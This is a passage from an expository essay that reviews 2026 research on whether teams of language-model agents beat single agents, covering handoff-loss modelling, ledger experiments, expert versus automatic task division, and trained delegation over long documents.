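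Tran and Kiela also compared real systems, using questions that require several linked facts. They gave a single agent and various teams the same maximum number of tokens to think with. In the team most like a single agent, a planner split the question into steps, and each agent passed its results to the next. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly and this team 37.9%, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 38.7%, and a team whose members debated their answers scored 42.0%.

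Of 1,175 questions, a single copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single copy got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other things, which sometimes led it to an answer the single copy had missed. It also drifted away from the question more often. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single copy got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but was lost before the end.

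When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the order reversed and the team did clearly better than the single agent. The single agent stayed slightly ahead when they deleted 70% of the tokens instead, or added irrelevant sentences. How well an agent uses its context therefore matters a great deal, and these questions were short enough for one agent to handle comfortably.

### Long contexts against handoffs

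Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, try to predict when dividing a task helps. A single agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up. A series of fresh agents avoids this, but each handoff adds some chance of failure, called the handoff loss, because the next agent works from a shortened record.

Let ε(c) be the chance of failing at a step when the context holds c tokens, and let

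g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c)).

For small chances of failure, g(c) is nearly the same as ε(c). Taking logarithms means that the losses from successive steps can simply be added up. If the task description has c₀ tokens and each step adds k more, one agent doing L steps has a total loss of

g(c₀ + k) + g(c₀ + 2k) + … + g(c₀ + Lk).

Now suppose that a fresh agent does each step after the first, starting from a note of s tokens. Each of these steps has a loss of g(c₀ + s + k) + h, where h is the handoff loss. If g rises in a straight line with slope λ, the fresh agents do better when

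L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

In Anchan and Sen's example, each step adds 400 tokens, each note is 300 tokens long, h is 0.02 and λ is 0.000005. The right-hand side is then 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5, so a single agent is better for up to 21 steps. If h is 0.05, it is better for up to 51 steps. If longer contexts cause no extra mistakes, λ is zero and the single agent is never worse, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion.

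Handing over after every step is often wasteful. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), or between four and five in this example. The million-step run could succeed with a handoff at every move only because h was practically zero. A loss of one in a thousand per handoff would have made success almost impossible, however well the agents voted.

### Testing the prediction on ledgers

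Anchan and Sen tested their model on ledgers, in which an agent had to keep a running balance through a list of transactions. Some transactions referred to an earlier one only by its number. A "release", for example, returned money that a transaction three to twelve places earlier had put on hold, but didn't repeat the amount. The agents ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. One system kept everything in a single growing conversation. The other started a fresh agent after every five transactions and gave it a note from the previous agent.

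The single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens, and 71% when it held more than 36,000.

To measure the handoff loss, the researchers had an agent process twelve transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once with a fresh agent and a note. The fresh agents made fewer mistakes, which lowered their loss over the five transactions by 0.146. Judging by the single agent's error rates, though, the shorter context alone should have lowered it by 0.172, so working from a note added 0.026. One note in a hundred also failed to pass on the balance correctly, which brought the handoff loss to 0.036, or about a 3.5% chance of failure.

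From these measurements, Anchan and Sen calculated that fresh agents should start to win at ten transactions. They tested both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths:

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Fresh agents, predicted | Fresh agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

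A ledger counted as a success if the agents handled every transaction other than percentage fees correctly and passed on the balance unchanged in every note. Percentage fees didn't count because an agent that receives a wrong balance will calculate the wrong fee even if its arithmetic is right.

The predictions were close, and the fresh agents won at every length. But all three lengths are above ten, so the experiment didn't test whether a single agent wins on shorter ledgers. The estimate of ten is uncertain, with a plausible range from 6 to 27. The handoff loss is even more uncertain, since the data are compatible with no loss or with one several times larger than estimated. The researchers settled the details of the calculation only after finishing all the runs.

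I think the contents of the notes matter even more. The researchers told each agent to record the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions. Since no transaction referred back more than twelve places, a good note contained everything the next agent could need. Someone taking notes on a novel or a scientific problem usually can't know what will matter later, and each handoff could therefore lose much more information.

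Long contexts also harm some kinds of work more than others. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of short arithmetic problems. The same model still got only about 5% of the numbers wrong. But it increasingly left out the separate answer line that the instructions at the beginning had asked for. The line was missing from none of the replies without the extra text and from a quarter of those with the most. A program that looked only for that line would have counted every reply without it as a failure.

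### Who chooses how to divide the task?

A financial task in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), by Jwalapuram and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence that the choice of method matters. The task buries the transactions of several investors in long tables of prices. When OpenAI's GPT-5 answered each question several times and the researchers took the most common answer, that answer was right 57.0% of the time. An expert designed a team of agents in which some extracted one investor's data, others did the calculations, and ordinary code coordinated them. With this design, GPT-5 scored 96.5% and cost only 16% more.

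Jwalapuram and colleagues also tried systems that organise teams of agents automatically. The best of these raised GPT-5's score by 6.0 points at 1.9 times the cost. The largest gain for any model was 6.6 points, at five times the cost. According to Anchan and Sen's account of the study, many of these systems collected several answers to the whole question instead of dividing it.

The expert's design also shows that each node needs a minimum level of ability. It raised the score of a weaker model, GPT-OSS, from 26.1% to 36.1%, but barely changed GPT-4o's, from 22.1% to 22.6%. GPT-4o made too many mistakes in finding and calculating the figures, and a better division of labour couldn't correct them. This task was designed to require planning and careful tracking of information, so the gap between the expert and automatic designs may be smaller on other tasks.

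Fixed methods have also done well on a wider range of tasks. In a recursive language model, the full text stays outside the context, and the model writes a program that cuts it up and calls further copies of the model on the pieces. In *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's program with a small set of tested operations for splitting a text, selecting pieces and combining results. Across nine models and four kinds of task, the fixed operations did better in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the largest average gain, 21.9 points, was among the weaker models. Some of this advantage came from avoiding programs that crashed or never stopped, rather than from dividing the text better.

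### Can a model learn to delegate?

In *HERMES* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026), models decided when to call other copies of themselves. Each copy had a window of 8,000 tokens, less than a tenth the length of the first Harry Potter book. The copy at the top could call up to six others to try the whole problem, solve part of it or check an answer. Together, the seven copies had at most 56,000 tokens of context.

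Stronger models did as well or better when they could delegate. But Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did much worse. It solved 37.1% of a set of math competition problems when working alone and 16.2% when it could delegate.

Li and colleagues then trained the model in two stages, first to imitate successful examples of delegation from two stronger models, and then on its own attempts, with a reward for each correct final answer. After training, it solved 47.3% of the problems when it could delegate. The original model solved 41.8% with a single window of 56,000 tokens, so the gain didn't come just from having more context.

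The training taught the model to delegate without making it much better at mathematics, since its score when working alone hardly changed. Another version, trained on mathematics without delegation, improved when working alone but still solved only 16.5% of the problems when it could delegate. This fits Rohin Shah's suspicion that participants in Ought's experiments lacked a shared procedure more than they lacked ability.

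However, the trained model rarely split a competition problem into parts. More often it asked for other attempts at the whole problem or had copies check earlier work. It did split problems that the researchers had made by joining two unrelated questions. A competition problem is short enough for every copy to read in full, so the model could choose between these strategies. The small window limited only how long each copy could reason.

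The trained model also improved when Li and colleagues let its copies call copies of their own, which it had not done in training. Its score rose to 55.6%, with up to 43 windows instead of seven. But on science questions it scored 24.1% with delegation, about the same as the original model's 23.6% without it.

### Documents far longer than the window

Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested a more severe limit. Each copy again had 8,000 tokens, but the documents contained up to 320,000, so no copy could read more than a small part. Besides thinking, a copy could only read a chosen stretch of the document or start another copy with a question.

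Without training, even strong models used these options badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 sometimes tried to read the whole document in one window, and sometimes passed the entire original question to another copy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 divided documents more sensibly, but created so many copies that 100 questions cost $300, and still counted some items more than once. Newer models helped write the training examples, but Sandlund doesn't report how well they divide documents without training.

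Sandlund trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on examples of good ways to divide a document. When the order of the text didn't matter, a copy of the model gave each half to another copy and combined their answers. When it did, each copy read one part, updated a running record and passed the record to the next copy.

Much of the difficulty is deciding what the other copies should report. One training task is to count the sections of a document in which sentences that contain a name outnumber those that don't. A copy may see only the end of one section and the beginning of the next, so it can't tell whether either section qualifies. It has to report both counts for each section it sees. Copies higher up add the counts, and only the top copy compares them. The top copy therefore has to work out what the others should count before it has read the document.

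On a test of questions about long collections of short items, the trained model answered 47.0% correctly when the document had 320,000 tokens, while GPT-5.4, which could read the whole document at once, answered 47.9% correctly. The trained model was slightly ahead at 80,000 tokens and nine percentage points behind at 160,000. Each score comes from only 30 questions, so these differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.4 was clearly better on short documents.

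Results on a second test depended heavily on the task. The trained model found every hidden fact at every length, but its score for identifying the most common words fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. Sandlund attributes this to copies that discard too much when they combine their word counts. In a long document, a word that is common overall may appear only a few times in each part, so a copy that reports only the most frequent words in its part can leave it out.
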